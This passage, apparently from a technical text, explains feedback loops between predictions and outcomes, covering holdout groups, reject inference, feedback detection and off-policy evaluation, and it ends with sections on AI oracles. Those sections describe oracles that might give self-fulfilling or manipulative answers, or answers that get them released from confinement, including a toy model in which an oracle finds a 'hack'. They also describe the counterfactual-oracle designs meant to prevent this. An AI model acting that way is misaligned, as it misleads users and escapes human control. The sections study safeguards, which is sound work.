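Halving the error means four times as many deteriorations. How much precision the hospital needs depends on the decision. A group of 100 patients would barely be enough to confirm that the untreated risk is still above the 30% threshold, since 40% is only about two standard errors above it. But 25 patients would usually be enough to notice that better nursing had cut the risk to 12%, because about three of them would deteriorate instead of ten. In that case, the experiment would also do very little harm, as treatment would be preventing only two deteriorations per hundred patients. Withholding treatment does the most harm when the old figure is still right. A hospital could start with a small group and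 stop as soon as the answer was clear.

### The objection to withholding

One objection to a holdout group is that its members are harmed for the benefit of others. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that somebody is harmed either way, because without a holdout group the score becomes outdated or biased and everyone gets worse predictions. They prove that as the population grows, the total harm can grow as slowly as $N^{2/3}$ with a holdout group, but grows at least in proportion to $N$ if the hospital never updates the score or retrains on everybody's records. In a population 1,000 times as large, the total harm could be about 100 times as great with a holdout group, but would be at least 1,000 times as great without one.

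The proof assumes that the underlying risk keeps drifting, that the harm from a score depends only on its average squared error, and that no other data reveal what the risk would be without the score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues concede that other methods could do better if hospitals record enough about what doctors do. Lower total harm doesn't settle the objection, because a patient who deteriorates without treatment gains nothing from the better predictions that others receive later. The researchers accept that a hospital must use a worse score if it is unacceptable for even one patient to go without one. They consider holdout groups easier to justify for less serious conditions that ordinary care usually catches, such as tooth decay.

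The hospital can reduce the harm by hiding only the score, so that staff still treat anyone who visibly needs treatment. Patients who got a score but no treatment are not a substitute for patients chosen at random, because staff had reasons for not treating them, which is why data from the ward's untreated patients suggested a risk of 28%. The model can still influence the care of patients whose scores are hidden if doctors learn which patients it usually flags and apply that to everyone. Assigning each doctor only patients with visible scores or only patients with hidden ones limits this, at least if doctors don't switch between the groups.

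A hospital could also randomise treatment only near the threshold. If it chose 30% because the benefit of treatment at that risk balances the side effects, then a patient at 29% or 31% loses little whether or not they are treated. The results would show whether patients with predictions near 30% have that risk, but they would not be reliable evidence about frail patients at 60%. This method would not work in the original ward, because every patient there has a predicted risk of 40%, too far from the threshold to be randomised.

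A staggered roll-out withholds the model only temporarily. If a hospital can train the staff of only two wards a month, it can choose the order at random and use the wards still waiting as the holdout group. This is easiest to defend when the delay is unavoidable. But the holdout group stops providing new data once the last ward gets the model, so a staggered roll-out helps with the first update but not with later ones.

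### Loans refused and payments blocked

Randomly reversing some decisions also helps when a lender sees repayment only on the loans it approved, a problem known as selective labels. If the lender's model wrongly rates a group as risky, the lender rejects everyone in the group and never sees the repayments that would reveal the model's error.

Suppose a lender earns $100 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses $1,000 on one that defaults, so it breaks even at a default rate of about 9%. Each year it rejects two groups of 1,000 applicants, both with a predicted default rate of 20%. People in the first group have recently moved to the country and have short credit histories, and 6% of them would default if approved. People in the second group have missed payments before, and 25% of them would default. The lender approves 200 applicants from each group at random. It makes about $6,800 on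 the newcomers and loses about $35,000 on the others, so the experiment costs about $28,200. Approving all the newcomers from then on would earn about $34,000 a year, so the lender would recover the cost within the first year.

When the lender retrains its model, each of these randomly approved applicants should count as five, because each had a one-in-five chance of approval. The lender can also reuse their records to compare whole approval policies. But about 50 people in the second group would default on loans they would not otherwise have had, which could damage their credit and leave them in debt.

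Lenders can avoid these costs by guessing the missing labels, a practice called reject inference. The simplest version fits a model to approved applicants, uses it to predict whether each rejected applicant would have repaid, and adds those predictions to the training data. In this example, most approved applicants with short histories might be people who closed their accounts after financial trouble. The model would then associate short histories with default, predict 20% for the newcomers, and learn the same 20% again from its own guesses. Other versions give extra weight to approved applicants who resemble the rejected ones, which works if the lender recorded everything relevant to its past decisions and approved some applicants of every kind. Still others assume that rejected applicants default, say, one and a half times as often as the model predicts. That would move the estimate for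 newcomers from 20% to 30%, further from the truth. Reject inference cannot replace the information from the 200 loans to newcomers.

Payment fraud creates the same gap, since a company that blocks a suspicious payment doesn't learn whether the customer was honest. Suppose it flags 10,000 payments a month, averaging $50 each, and blocks all but a random 1% of them. If 70 of the 100 payments it lets through turn out to be fraudulent, the company loses $3,500. But it can now estimate that about 30% of the payments it blocks are honest, with a standard error of 4.6 points, so it is turning away roughly 3,000 legitimate payments a month. It could reduce the losses by releasing the most suspicious payments less often, but each one it released would then need more weight in the estimate, making the estimate less precise.

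### Measuring feedback with small random changes

Institutions often can't switch a prediction off, even for a few cases, because other software depends on it. They may not know everyone who uses it. Chamandy, Muralidharan and Wager (2015), in *Teaching Statistics at Google Scale*, imagine a model that predicts whether a search query has commercial intent. One of its inputs is the price advertisers pay per click. Another team starts using the predictions to decide how many advertisements to consider for each query. More advertisements mean more competition and higher prices, so the model rates the query as even more commercial the following week. This loop forms without retraining, because the prediction changes the model's inputs.

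Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2013), in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, measure such loops by adding a little random noise to every published prediction. They define feedback in terms of potential outcomes. For case $i$, let $\hat y_i$ be the current prediction, $q_i(y)$ the next prediction if the system publishes $y$ now, and $q_i(\varnothing)$ the next prediction if it had never published any. The feedback is the difference

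$$q_i(\hat y_i)-q_i(\varnothing).$$

Nobody can observe both terms for the same case. A strong correlation between this week's and next week's predictions doesn't help either, because a commercial query usually stays commercial. But if the system publishes $\hat y_i+\nu_i$, where $\nu_i$ is noise from a random number generator, the noise can be related to the next prediction only through feedback. If feedback is proportional to the published prediction, a simple regression estimates its strength:

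$$\hat\beta=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(q,\nu)}{\mathrm{Var}(\nu)},$$

where $q$ is the next prediction that the system in fact makes.

A $\hat\beta$ of 0.3 means that publishing a prediction one unit higher raises the next one by 0.3. The standard error is roughly the spread of the next predictions divided by $\sqrt n$ times the spread of the noise. With 100,000 cases, a spread of 1 in the predictions and a spread of 0.1 in the noise, it is about 0.03. Subtracting the part of the next prediction that can be predicted from the current one reduces the standard error further. Wager and colleagues also extend the method to feedback that follows a curve or jumps at a threshold.

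They tested it on a classifier from a live search engine, but simulated the feedback. They fit the classifier on half of about 100,000 data points from historical logs. In the other half, they used about half a dozen rules to raise certain inputs whenever the previous prediction was positive. Over five simulated periods, the method recovered the general shape of the feedback, including a jump at zero, where they had told it to look for one. It did so even though the rules broke its assumption that feedback depends only on the published prediction. The test shows that the method can find realistic feedback in realistic data, but it doesn't show that the live system had any.

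Adding more noise makes feedback easier to measure but makes the published predictions worse. In a separate simulation, Chamandy and colleagues used the estimated feedback to correct each week's predictions for a year. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.7 worked well, while 0.1 made the corrections erratic and 1.3 made the predictions poor from the start.

Small noise also measures feedback only near the predictions that the system already makes. Under the ward's gradual policy, raising the announced risk by a point lowers the deterioration rate by 1.5 points, and noise would reveal this with enough patients. Under the sharp 30% rule, moving a prediction of 40% up or down by two points changes nobody's treatment, so the test would find no feedback even though the ward's predictions swing between 40% and 10%. The method also can't detect an effect that shifts every prediction by the same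 amount.

### Testing before there is a model

Larger changes to predictions can reveal effects that small changes don't. *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) proposes assigning each case a yes-or-no prediction at random, before training a model, and comparing the outcomes of the two groups. Random assignment matters because a real predictor gives high-risk labels to people who are already at higher risk, so their outcomes would differ even if nobody acted on the labels.

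Let $d$ be the difference between the outcome rates after the two predictions, and $m$ the average of those rates. Their formula for the number of cases needed in each group then simplifies to

$$N=\frac{2c\,m(1-m)}{d^2},$$

where $c$ is 3.84 for the usual 5% significance level. In the ward, a random "high risk" label leads to treatment and a 10% deterioration rate, while "low risk" leads to no treatment and a 40% rate. The formula gives 16 patients per group. To tell 20% from 22%, it gives about 3,200. These figures are optimistic, because they are the sizes at which an average result only just reaches significance, so chance would hide the effect about half the time. Detecting it four times out of five takes roughly twice as many cases.

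Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for effects too small to detect with a given number of cases. They mapped these regions in simulations, some of which added artificial feedback to public datasets on subjects such as diabetes, loans and Titanic passengers. As expected, the regions shrank as the groups grew. They were also smaller when only wrong predictions affected outcomes, as when a patient who could have survived is predicted to die and gets palliative care.

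To test the method on real behaviour, they used records from the fashion website ZOZOTOWN, which had placed some recommended items on the left, centre or right of the page at random. They treated the position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. Position affected clicks in the men's section (p = 0.014), but they found no effect in the women's (p = 0.87). The men's effect was so small that the test detected it in only 52% of random samples of 100,000. It detected an effect in 1.6% of the corresponding women's samples, which they count as false alarms, although failing to find an effect doesn't prove that there is none. Because a position on a page isn't really a prediction, this case tests the statistics more than feedback from a model.

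The method compares only overall rates, so opposite effects can cancel out. If a "high risk" label led to care that helped half of the patients and harmed the other half equally, the two groups would have the same outcomes and the test would show no effect. Gower-Winter and Krempl acknowledge that the test can establish that predictions affect outcomes but can't rule it out. The method is also more demanding for staff than a holdout group. Clinicians who don't see a score use their own judgment, but a random label gives them false information about some of their patients. In the ward, about five of the 16 patients labelled "low risk" would deteriorate because of the label.

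## Evaluating a different policy from logged decisions

Holdout groups and random labels require new data for each question. If an institution's decisions already vary, whether by design or because staff differ, it can often use its existing records to estimate how another decision rule would have performed. The ward would then estimate what share of its patients would deteriorate if staff followed a different rule, instead of predicting what will happen to a particular patient. Researchers call this off-policy evaluation. Using the same records to find the best rule is called off-policy learning.

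### Reweighting the ward's records

Each record needs four items: the features $X_i$, the action $A_i$, the outcome $Y_i$ and the propensity $e_i$ of the action taken. Let $\pi_0(a\mid x)$ be the old policy's propensity to take action $a$ for a case with features $x$, and $\pi(a\mid x)$ the new policy's. If the new policy is a fixed rule, $\pi$ is 1 for the action it prescribes and 0 for any other. The estimated outcome rate under the new policy, called its value, is

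$$\hat V(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\,Y_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{\pi(A_i\mid X_i)}{e_i}.$$

To see why this is right on average, take all the cases with features $x$. Action $a$ occurs among them with probability $\pi_0(a\mid x)$, so their average contribution is

$$\sum_a\pi_0(a\mid x)\,\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_0(a\mid x)}\,E[Y\mid x,a]=\sum_a\pi(a\mid x)\,E[Y\mid x,a].$$

The old policy's action probabilities cancel, leaving the average outcome under the new policy. This requires the same assumptions as estimating the untreated risk, except that overlap is needed only for actions the new policy would take.

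In the ward's records from before any model, staff treated 80% of the frail patients and 20% of the robust ones. The rule "treat only the frail" agrees with what staff did for 400 treated frail patients, of whom 60 deteriorated, and 400 untreated robust patients, of whom 80 did. All of these actions had a propensity of 0.8, so the estimate is

$$\frac{60}{0.8}+\frac{80}{0.8}=175$$

deteriorations per 1,000 patients. This is the true rate of 17.5%, and the hospital gets it without treating anybody differently.

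The opposite rule, "treat only the robust", matches the decisions logged for 100 untreated frail patients and 100 treated robust ones. The estimate is $60/0.2+5/0.2=325$ deteriorations, or 32.5%, which is also correct. But it comes from only 200 records, each counted as five patients. One extra deterioration in those records would raise the estimate by half a percentage point, four times as much as for the other rule.

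A common summary of this loss is the effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, where $w$ is a record's weight. It is 800 for "treat only the frail" and 200 for "treat only the robust". Unequal weights reduce it below the number of matching records. "Treat nobody" matches 500 records, but its effective sample size is 320, because each untreated frail patient has four times the weight of an untreated robust one.

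### Reducing the noise

Developers can make such estimates steadier in several ways. They can cap the largest weights (clipping). They can divide the estimate by the average weight, which should be close to 1 but varies by chance. They can use a doubly robust estimate, this time starting from a model's predicted outcome under the new policy. The table shows the average result for 1,000 records and, in brackets, the standard error in percentage points. The doubly robust row assumes an accurate model of each patient's risk with and without treatment.

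| Method | Treat only the frail | Treat only the robust |
|---|---|---|
| Plain weighting | 17.5% (1.4) | 32.5% (3.9) |
| Weights capped at 2.5 | 17.5% (1.4) | 16.3% (1.9) |
| Divided by the average weight | 17.5% (1.3) | 32.5% (3.3) |
| Doubly robust | 17.5% (1.3) | 32.5% (2.8) |

Capping halves the noise for "treat only the robust", but it also halves the estimate, so the worse rule now looks better than the good one. Lowering the weights makes policies unlike the logged one look safer than they are if the outcome is a harm, and less attractive than they are if it is a benefit such as a click.

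*Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) describes discarding records with very large weights and reporting how much the discarded part could matter. Suppose the hospital evaluates "treat nobody" and discards weights above 2. It loses all the untreated frail patients, who represent the frail half of the ward. The robust half contributes 10 percentage points and the missing half could contribute anything from 0 to 50, so the rate lies between 10% and 60%, before allowing for chance error. A range this wide means the institution needs to try the neglected actions more often. If the range is narrow but the chance error is large, more data from the same policy is enough.

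No adjustment can recover the outcomes of an action that nobody tried. If staff had treated every frail patient, the weighted estimate for "treat only the robust" would be 2.5%, because only robust patients' records would match that policy. The average weight would be 0.5 instead of about 1, a clear warning. Dividing by the average weight would remove that warning and raise the estimate to 5%, still far from the correct 32.5%. A doubly robust estimate would rely on the model's extrapolation to untreated frail patients.

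### Advertisements on Bing

Online systems suit this method because software can randomise its own choices and record the exact probability of each one. On the search engine Bing, an advertisement needs a minimum score, called a reserve, to appear above the search results. Bottou and colleagues studied how changing these reserves would affect clicks and revenue.

Comparing click rates in ordinary logs can be misleading. In one sample, users clicked on the second advertisement 7.5% of the time when the system expected the top one to attract many clicks, and 6.2% otherwise. But when the researchers split the pages into two groups by the second advertisement's own predicted click rate, users clicked on it less often when the top one was expected to attract many clicks (4.8% against 5.1% in one group, and 15.6% against 18.1% in the other). The overall gap probably arises because people who are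 looking for something to buy click more on every advertisement.

The researchers therefore multiplied the reserves for each page by a random number that averaged 1 and fell between 0.52 and 1.74 in 95% of cases. They collected 22 million result pages over five weeks. To estimate the effect of lower reserves, they gave more weight to pages that had drawn a low number. At the same time, they ran another set of pages with reserves about 18% lower. The number of prominent advertisements, the clicks and the revenue on those pages closely matched the estimates. The randomisation slightly increased the number of prominent advertisements but didn't significantly change clicks or revenue.

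The same data gave useful estimates over a much wider range of reserves when the analysis used the fact that users see the advertisements and not the scores behind them. Different random numbers can produce the same page, so one can compare the chance of that page under each policy instead of the chance of the exact number. If a set of advertisements would appear 34% of the time under the new policy and 22% under the old, its clicks get a weight of 34/22, or about 1.5. Estimating revenue takes an extra step, because the hidden scores also affect the prices that advertisers pay.

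A controlled experiment answers the same kind of question more directly, but Bottou and colleagues note that each one typically takes a couple of months and requires fully implementing the change. With the randomised pages, they could also estimate the effect of changes such as setting different reserves for different queries, without collecting new data.

### Ratings that people choose to give

In a recommendation system, the missing outcomes are often ratings that users never gave. People mostly watch films they expect to like, so the recorded ratings are too favourable. In *Recommendations as Treatments*, Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) treat showing someone a film like giving a patient a drug, and weight each rating by the inverse of the probability of observing it.

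They first showed that an unweighted test can rank the worse model higher. Using a film dataset with the missing ratings filled in artificially, they compared a model that predicted five stars for some one-star films with a model that predicted five stars for the same number of four-star films. The true average errors were 0.102 and 0.026 stars. But people seldom rate films they dislike, so a test on the observed ratings gave 0.011 and 0.173, reversing the order. With weighting, the estimates matched the true errors on average.

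The researchers also trained models on over 300,000 ratings of songs that Yahoo users had chosen themselves, then tested them on ratings of randomly chosen songs. The mean squared error was 1.891 without weights and 0.989 with them. In a second dataset, where 290 people rated coats in a simulated shop, the error fell less, from 1.202 to 1.093. The Yahoo result depended on randomised data, because the researchers used 5% of the random ratings to estimate the propensities.

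### Clicks that depend on position

Search engines have a similar problem, since a result near the bottom of the page gets few clicks even if it is relevant. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2016) weights each click by the inverse of the chance that the user looked at the result's position, instead of giving the model that position as an input and holding it constant later.

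Randomly swapping the top result with one further down gives an estimate of how often users look at the lower position compared with the top. Suppose users click on a result 20% of the time when it is at the top and 4% when it is tenth. Since the result is the same in both places, users must look at the tenth position a fifth as often, and each click there should count as five clicks at the top. The experiment affects only a small part of the traffic, and the clicks used for training can come from the ordinary rankings.

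The researchers tried this on a live search engine for scientific articles. They ran the swaps for seven days and trained on about 7,200 clicks from 21 days of ordinary use. They then mixed results from two rankings on the same page and recorded which ranking attracted more clicks. The weighted model won 87 comparisons against the existing hand-tuned ranking, lost 48 and tied 83. Against the same type of model trained without weights, it won 95, lost 60 and tied 102. Both differences were statistically significant despite the small numbers.

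In simulations with plentiful data, the weighted model approached the performance of one trained on complete relevance judgments, while the unweighted model stopped improving. With little data, the unweighted model did better because its estimates were less noisy.

Later work on real clicks has found biases besides position. *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Query-Level Click Propensity Estimation* (2025) reports that one established correction works well on simulated clicks but less well on records from the Chinese search engine Baidu. Among the Baidu searches with at least one click, about two thirds had one click, a third had two, and 1.2% had more. Users apparently stop once they have found what they need, so a good result can go unclicked because another good result was above it. Users also differ in how they browse. Niu, Yan and Wen (2025), in *Addressing Personalized Bias for Unbiased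 Learning to Rank*, propose an estimator that allows for this and prove that it is less noisy than calculating a user-dependent propensity each time a result is shown. *A Causal Information-Flow Framework for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank* (2026) notes that most methods still correct for only one kind of bias at a time.

### A million possible actions

The ward has two actions, but a bookshop might have a million. If it recommends books uniformly at random, a rule that picks one particular book for each customer will match about one record in a million. Researchers have tried grouping similar items and calculating the weights for whole groups. That reduces the noise, but the weighted outcomes then show only which group is best, not which item within it.

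Aouali and Sakhi (2025), in *Off-Policy Learning in Large Action Spaces*, argue that for learning a policy, noisy estimates are not the main obstacle. The usual approach, which the Bing, Yahoo and article-search researchers all followed in some form, is to search for the model with the best weighted estimate. Aouali and Sakhi prove that with many actions, this search can stall for a long time or end at one of a huge number of poor solutions. They instead maximise

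$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n g_i\,\log\pi(A_i\mid X_i),$$

where $g_i$ is larger for actions that turned out well. The model learns to imitate the recorded actions, and imitates the successful ones more. For a common type of model, this objective has no inferior peaks where the search could get stuck.

The imitation objectives produced better policies than the other approaches on three public datasets, with 60,000, 200,000 and a million items. They were also much less sensitive to training settings. But they were useless for estimating how good a policy was, with errors too large to fit on the same chart as those of the other methods. A developer who learns a policy this way therefore needs another method to evaluate it.

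The simplest version, in which $g_i$ is just the reward, also keeps part of the feedback loop. Suppose users like one book 60% of the time and another 40%, but the old system showed the worse book 90% of the time. With unlimited data, the new policy shows each book in proportion to its old frequency times its reward, so it still shows the worse one 86% of the time, and 80% after another round of retraining. Dividing the reward by the propensity removes this effect, so the share falls to 40% after one round, as long as the old system showed both books often enough.

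### Making experiments cheaper

Off-policy methods have not replaced live experiments, in which a company randomly assigns users to the old or the new system. According to *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods* (2026), estimates from old records are far less accurate, so companies typically use them to screen candidate systems and often make the final choice with an experiment. *Dear Algo* (2026), a study of search and recommendation, couldn't use off-policy methods because it lacked recorded propensities and enough examples of the actions in question.

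A newer idea is to use the weights within the experiment. Jeunen (2026), in *Accelerating A/B-Tests with Counterfactual Estimation*, starts from the observation that when two policies would take the same action, the outcome reveals nothing about which is better. If a share $p$ of cases goes to policy $\pi$ and the rest to $\pi'$, each outcome gets the weight

$$\frac{\pi(A\mid X)-\pi'(A\mid X)}{p\,\pi(A\mid X)+(1-p)\,\pi'(A\mid X)},$$

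which is zero wherever the policies agree.

Suppose the hospital compares "treat only the frail" with "treat everybody" by assigning 500 patients to each rule, and the true difference is 7.5 percentage points. Both rules treat the frail, so frail patients' outcomes only add noise to the comparison. An ordinary comparison has a standard error of 2.2 points. Jeunen's method, which also subtracts a constant from the outcomes to reduce noise, has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the hospital could match the ordinary comparison's precision with less than half as many patients.

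Jeunen proves that the method is never noisier than the ordinary comparison and tests it in simulations. *Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation* (2025) also reports large reductions in error when the policies are similar. Policies are usually similar when a company makes small updates, and the difference between them is then hard to detect with an ordinary experiment.

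### Treating those who benefit most

The same records can show whom an action helps. Instead of predicting the outcome, a developer can predict the effect of treatment,

$$\tau(x)=E[Y^0-Y^1\mid X=x],$$

which is how much treatment lowers the risk. The ward's weighted records give a benefit of 45 percentage points for frail patients and 15 for robust ones.

Frail patients have both the highest risk and the largest benefit from the drug, so the hospital can rank patients by either one with the same result here. But suppose the ward also has critically ill patients whom the drug can barely help, and only enough of it for 100 people.

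| Group | Risk untreated | Risk treated | Deteriorations prevented by 100 treatments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critically ill | 90% | 85% | 5 |
| Frail | 60% | 15% | 45 |
| Robust | 20% | 5% | 15 |

If staff give the drug to the patients at highest risk, they prevent 5 deteriorations instead of 45. Even giving it to the patients at lowest risk would prevent 15. The untreated risks are all correct, but they aren't enough to decide who should get the drug. Advertisers have the same problem when they target the customers most likely to buy, since many of those customers would have bought anyway.

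Effects are harder to check than risks, because each patient's outcome is observed under only one action. A hospital can still turn the predicted effects into a rule and estimate the rule's value. In the original ward, "treat anyone with a predicted benefit above 20 points" means treating only frail patients, so the rule's estimated rate is again 17.5%. Effect estimates are also noisier than risk estimates, since each combines the errors of two risk estimates. For robust patients, the standard error is about 3 points for the benefit, compared with 2 for the untreated risk.

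### What the value of a policy leaves out

An administrator choosing between rules can use the 17.5% directly, but it isn't any patient's risk. Under that rule, the treated frail patients have a 15% risk and the untreated robust patients have a 20% risk. Off-policy learning can work without predicting individual outcomes. For example, Aouali and Sakhi's models give the probability of recommending each item, not the probability that a customer will enjoy it.

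The estimates also depend heavily on correct propensities. If the hospital wrongly assumed that staff treated half of each group, it would estimate a rate of 28% for "treat only the frail" and 13% for "treat only the robust", and choose the worse rule. The average weights would be 1.6 and 0.4, so a simple check would catch this mistake. Joachims and colleagues found that overestimating small propensities did little harm in their simulations, while underestimating them could do a lot, because it gives a few records very large weights. A computer can record the probability it used for each decision, but a hospital has to estimate how likely a doctor was to treat, which brings back the problem of unrecorded causes.

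If the hospital adopts the winning rule, it also loses the variation in decisions it would need to repeat the evaluation later, unless it deliberately keeps some.

A feedback loop can also pass through users. Suppose 10% of readers click on a sensational headline and 8% on an ordinary one, but readers come back the next day 85% of the time after sensational headlines and 90% after ordinary ones. If each visit shows one headline, a site with only sensational headlines gets about 0.67 clicks from a reader before she leaves for good, and a site with only ordinary ones gets 0.8. An estimate that treats each visit as a separate case ranks the sensational headlines higher.

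Bottou and colleagues explicitly excluded such reactions by asking what would have happened if neither users nor advertisers had responded to the change. Their successful check has the same limit. It couldn't show whether users would learn to ignore advertisements under permanently lower reserves, because they assigned individual pages to the lower reserves regardless of who was searching, so the same person could see pages from both systems.

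In principle, a developer can evaluate a whole series of decisions by multiplying their weights. But if the old policy chose between two actions with equal probability each day, only about one user in 1,024 would match a new rule for ten days in a row. Keeping the same users on one policy for months avoids this problem. *Dear Algo* warns that a short experiment can miss both feedback loops and long-term effects on users.

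## Predictions made as if nobody will read them

In most of the feedback loops described so far, the model influences outcomes only by accident. If a predictor could work out how people would react to its answers, and its developers rewarded it for accuracy, it might systematically give answers that make themselves true. The ECMO example already contains this incentive, because a forecast of 0% survival keeps patients off the machine, and their deaths then give the forecast a perfect score.

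AI safety researchers discuss this problem in terms of oracles, which are AI systems that only answer questions. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes imagine an oracle whose stock market forecasts everyone trusts. People buy when it predicts a rise and sell when it predicts a fall, which moves prices in the predicted direction. Either forecast would be correct, so something other than the facts has to determine which one the oracle gives.

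When several predictions would each come true if announced, an oracle could choose among them by their expected score. Suppose that announcing an 80% chance of some event makes the chance 80%, and announcing 30% makes it 30%. The expected squared error is 0.16 for the first announcement and 0.21 for the second, so an oracle that minimises this error will announce 80% and make the event more likely, although nobody asked it to. Rubi and Johannes worry about a very capable system doing this, since the most predictable futures may be ones in which humans are dead or under the control of a hostile AI. The argument is theoretical, and the closest evidence in this literature comes from small simulations like Hudson's, where forecasters could influence a decision.

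### Scoring only the erased answers

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) propose the counterfactual oracle. As a worst case, they assume that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and that at least one possible answer would get people to release it from its confinement, which would earn it the highest possible reward. Shutting the oracle down before anyone reads its answer would remove its incentive to give that answer, but also any incentive to give a useful one.

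The solution is to erase a small share of the answers at random. After the oracle answers, a random draw decides whether to erase the answer. If it is erased, nobody ever sees it, and an automatic system waits for the real outcome and scores the answer against it. Otherwise, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and then people read the answer.

Let $F$ be the quantity in question, $o$ the oracle's answer, $E$ the erasure event and $e$ its probability. $I_E$ is 1 if erasure happens and 0 otherwise, and $S$ is a proper scoring rule such as $-(F-o)^2$. The reward and its expected value are

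$$R=I_E\,S(F,o),\qquad \mathbb{E}[R]=e\,\mathbb{E}[S(F,o)\mid E].$$

An erased answer can't affect $F$, so the best answer is $o=\mathbb{E}[F\mid E]$, the expected value of $F$ when nobody reads the answer. The oracle gains nothing by tricking readers, because its reward is always zero when someone reads the answer. The erased cases are in effect a holdout group with the prediction withheld, so in a hospital the oracle would estimate a patient's risk under ordinary care, not the risk without treatment.

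Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the forecast, the companies' profits ranged from 0 to 25. If people saw it, the profit was 70% of that original amount plus 60% of the forecast. For a company that would have made 6, the network learned to forecast 6, but when people read that forecast, the company made $4.2+3.6=7.8$. The network's error fell to zero on erased forecasts, which nobody read, but not on the ones people read. A forecast of 10.5 would have come true when read, since $4.2+0.6\times10.5=10.5$, but the network did not learn to give it because it would have been wrong by 4.5 when erased.

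With erasure probability $e$, the design needs $1/e$ questions on average to produce one scored answer, so at 1%, 1,000 scored answers take about 100,000 questions. Raising the probability to 10% cuts that to 10,000, but users lose one answer in ten. Armstrong and O'Rourke allow several questions to share one erasure, which makes scores arrive in batches without changing the average number of questions per scored answer. An answer also can't be scored until the outcome is known, so the oracle can't be trained on a forecast about the next decade until ten years later.

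The automatic system must be able to judge the answer, which limits the questions that can be asked. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is useful only if somebody tests the treatment whenever an erasure occurs.

### Four oracles in a toy model

Armstrong later compared four designs in a simple simulation. An oracle announces a number $x$ between −5 and 5, and an outcome $y$ follows whose average $f(x)$ and standard deviation $g(x)$ both depend on the announcement. The oracle's expected loss, measured by squared error, is

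$$(x-f(x))^2+g(x)^2.$$

Two announcements, −2 and 4, are right on average. After −2, outcomes have a standard deviation of 1, so the loss is 1. After 4, the standard deviation is 4 and the loss is 16. The lowest loss the oracle can get without hacking or tricking anyone is 0.25, by announcing −2.5, after which the outcome is always −3. Armstrong also added a narrow region around 2.5 where the loss is zero because the oracle has found a way to hack the set-up or trick people.

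| Design | Final answer | Expected loss when people read it |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores its own influence | 4 in 69.3% of runs, −5 in the rest | 16 or 9 |
| Picks from 11 whole numbers | −2 or −3, about equally often | 1 |
| Picks from 101 numbers, 0.1 apart | 2.5, the hack | 0 |
| Counterfactual, with 10% erasure | 1 | 2 |

The oracle that doesn't account for its influence announces the average of all past outcomes, much like a model that developers keep retraining on pooled records. Although it isn't designed to manipulate anyone, it performs worst, and its loss is higher at the end of training than early on.

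The two oracles that pick from a list try every option and then stick with the one that had the lowest average loss. The oracle with 101 options finds the hack this way, but the one with 11 doesn't, because its list happens not to contain it. Armstrong and O'Rourke's second proposal, the low-bandwidth oracle, also uses a short list, restricted to answers that people already consider safe. This prevents dangerous messages but not self-fulfilling ones, since naming a company from an approved list can still push up its share price.

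When an erasure replaces the announcement with 0, outcomes average 1. The counterfactual oracle learns only from these turns, so it settles on 1. Armstrong reports that its loss goes to zero, but that figure leaves out the random variation in outcomes, which would add 1, as it does for an announcement of −2, where the first term is zero. When people read the answer 1, the average outcome is 2, so the loss is $1+1=2$. The counterfactual oracle is less accurate about the real world than the oracle with 11 options, but it gains nothing from the hack, which works only if people read the answer.

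### When the world without the answer is the wrong one

Someone who treats a counterfactual answer as an ordinary forecast can be badly misled. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that such an answer assumes the person never learns it, and this assumption is false once she has read it. In his example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, knowing that her investors will read the answer too. The chance is 40% if the oracle gives no answer, but announcing 40% discourages people enough to lower it to 31%.

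Ignoring a prediction's own effect is an advantage when the prediction serves as a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that when we ask about future risks, we want predictions that lead people to stop them from coming true. A town deciding whether to evacuate needs to know what a flood would do if nobody got a warning. The same work describes a variant that erases answers only in the planning world, the model that the system uses to choose its answer. Users would no longer lose answers to erasure, but the prediction would depend on how well that model represents a world without the answer.

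The oracle might help estimate how far apart the two worlds are. *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (Armstrong, 2019) shows that the design doesn't need a reward. A system that predicts the next observation can receive a special message whenever an erasure happens, and then always predict as if that message had arrived. Comparing this prediction with the one it makes without the message shows how much influence the answer could have. For the company above, the two predictions would be 6 and 10.5. But 10.5 is the self-fulfilling forecast that the design was meant to avoid, and if there are several such forecasts, the comparison depends on which one the system finds.

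### Asking another oracle

People who lose an answer will want to ask again. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against putting the same question to a second oracle after an erasure, because the first oracle may then predict a world in which people read the second oracle's answer, and the guarantee would no longer hold. Rubi and Johannes doubt that users would heed this warning, since they could easily ask again in different words.

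Two organisations with separate oracles could cause the same problem even if each followed its own rules. Suppose both oracles forecast the profit of the company that would make 6 without a forecast, and the market reacts to whichever forecast it sees. When the first oracle's answer is erased, people still read the second's. If the second forecasts 6, the profit is 7.8, so the first learns to predict 7.8. The second then learns to predict 8.88, and the forecasts keep rising until both reach 10.5, the self-fulfilling forecast. Occasionally erasing both answers barely helps. If each answer has an independent 1% chance of erasure, both are erased once in 10,000 questions, and the forecasts settle at about 10.4.

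A comment on *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* suggests coordinating the random draws. If a single draw erased both oracles' answers, each oracle would learn to predict 6. This coordination requires every organisation with an influential oracle, including competitors, to take part.

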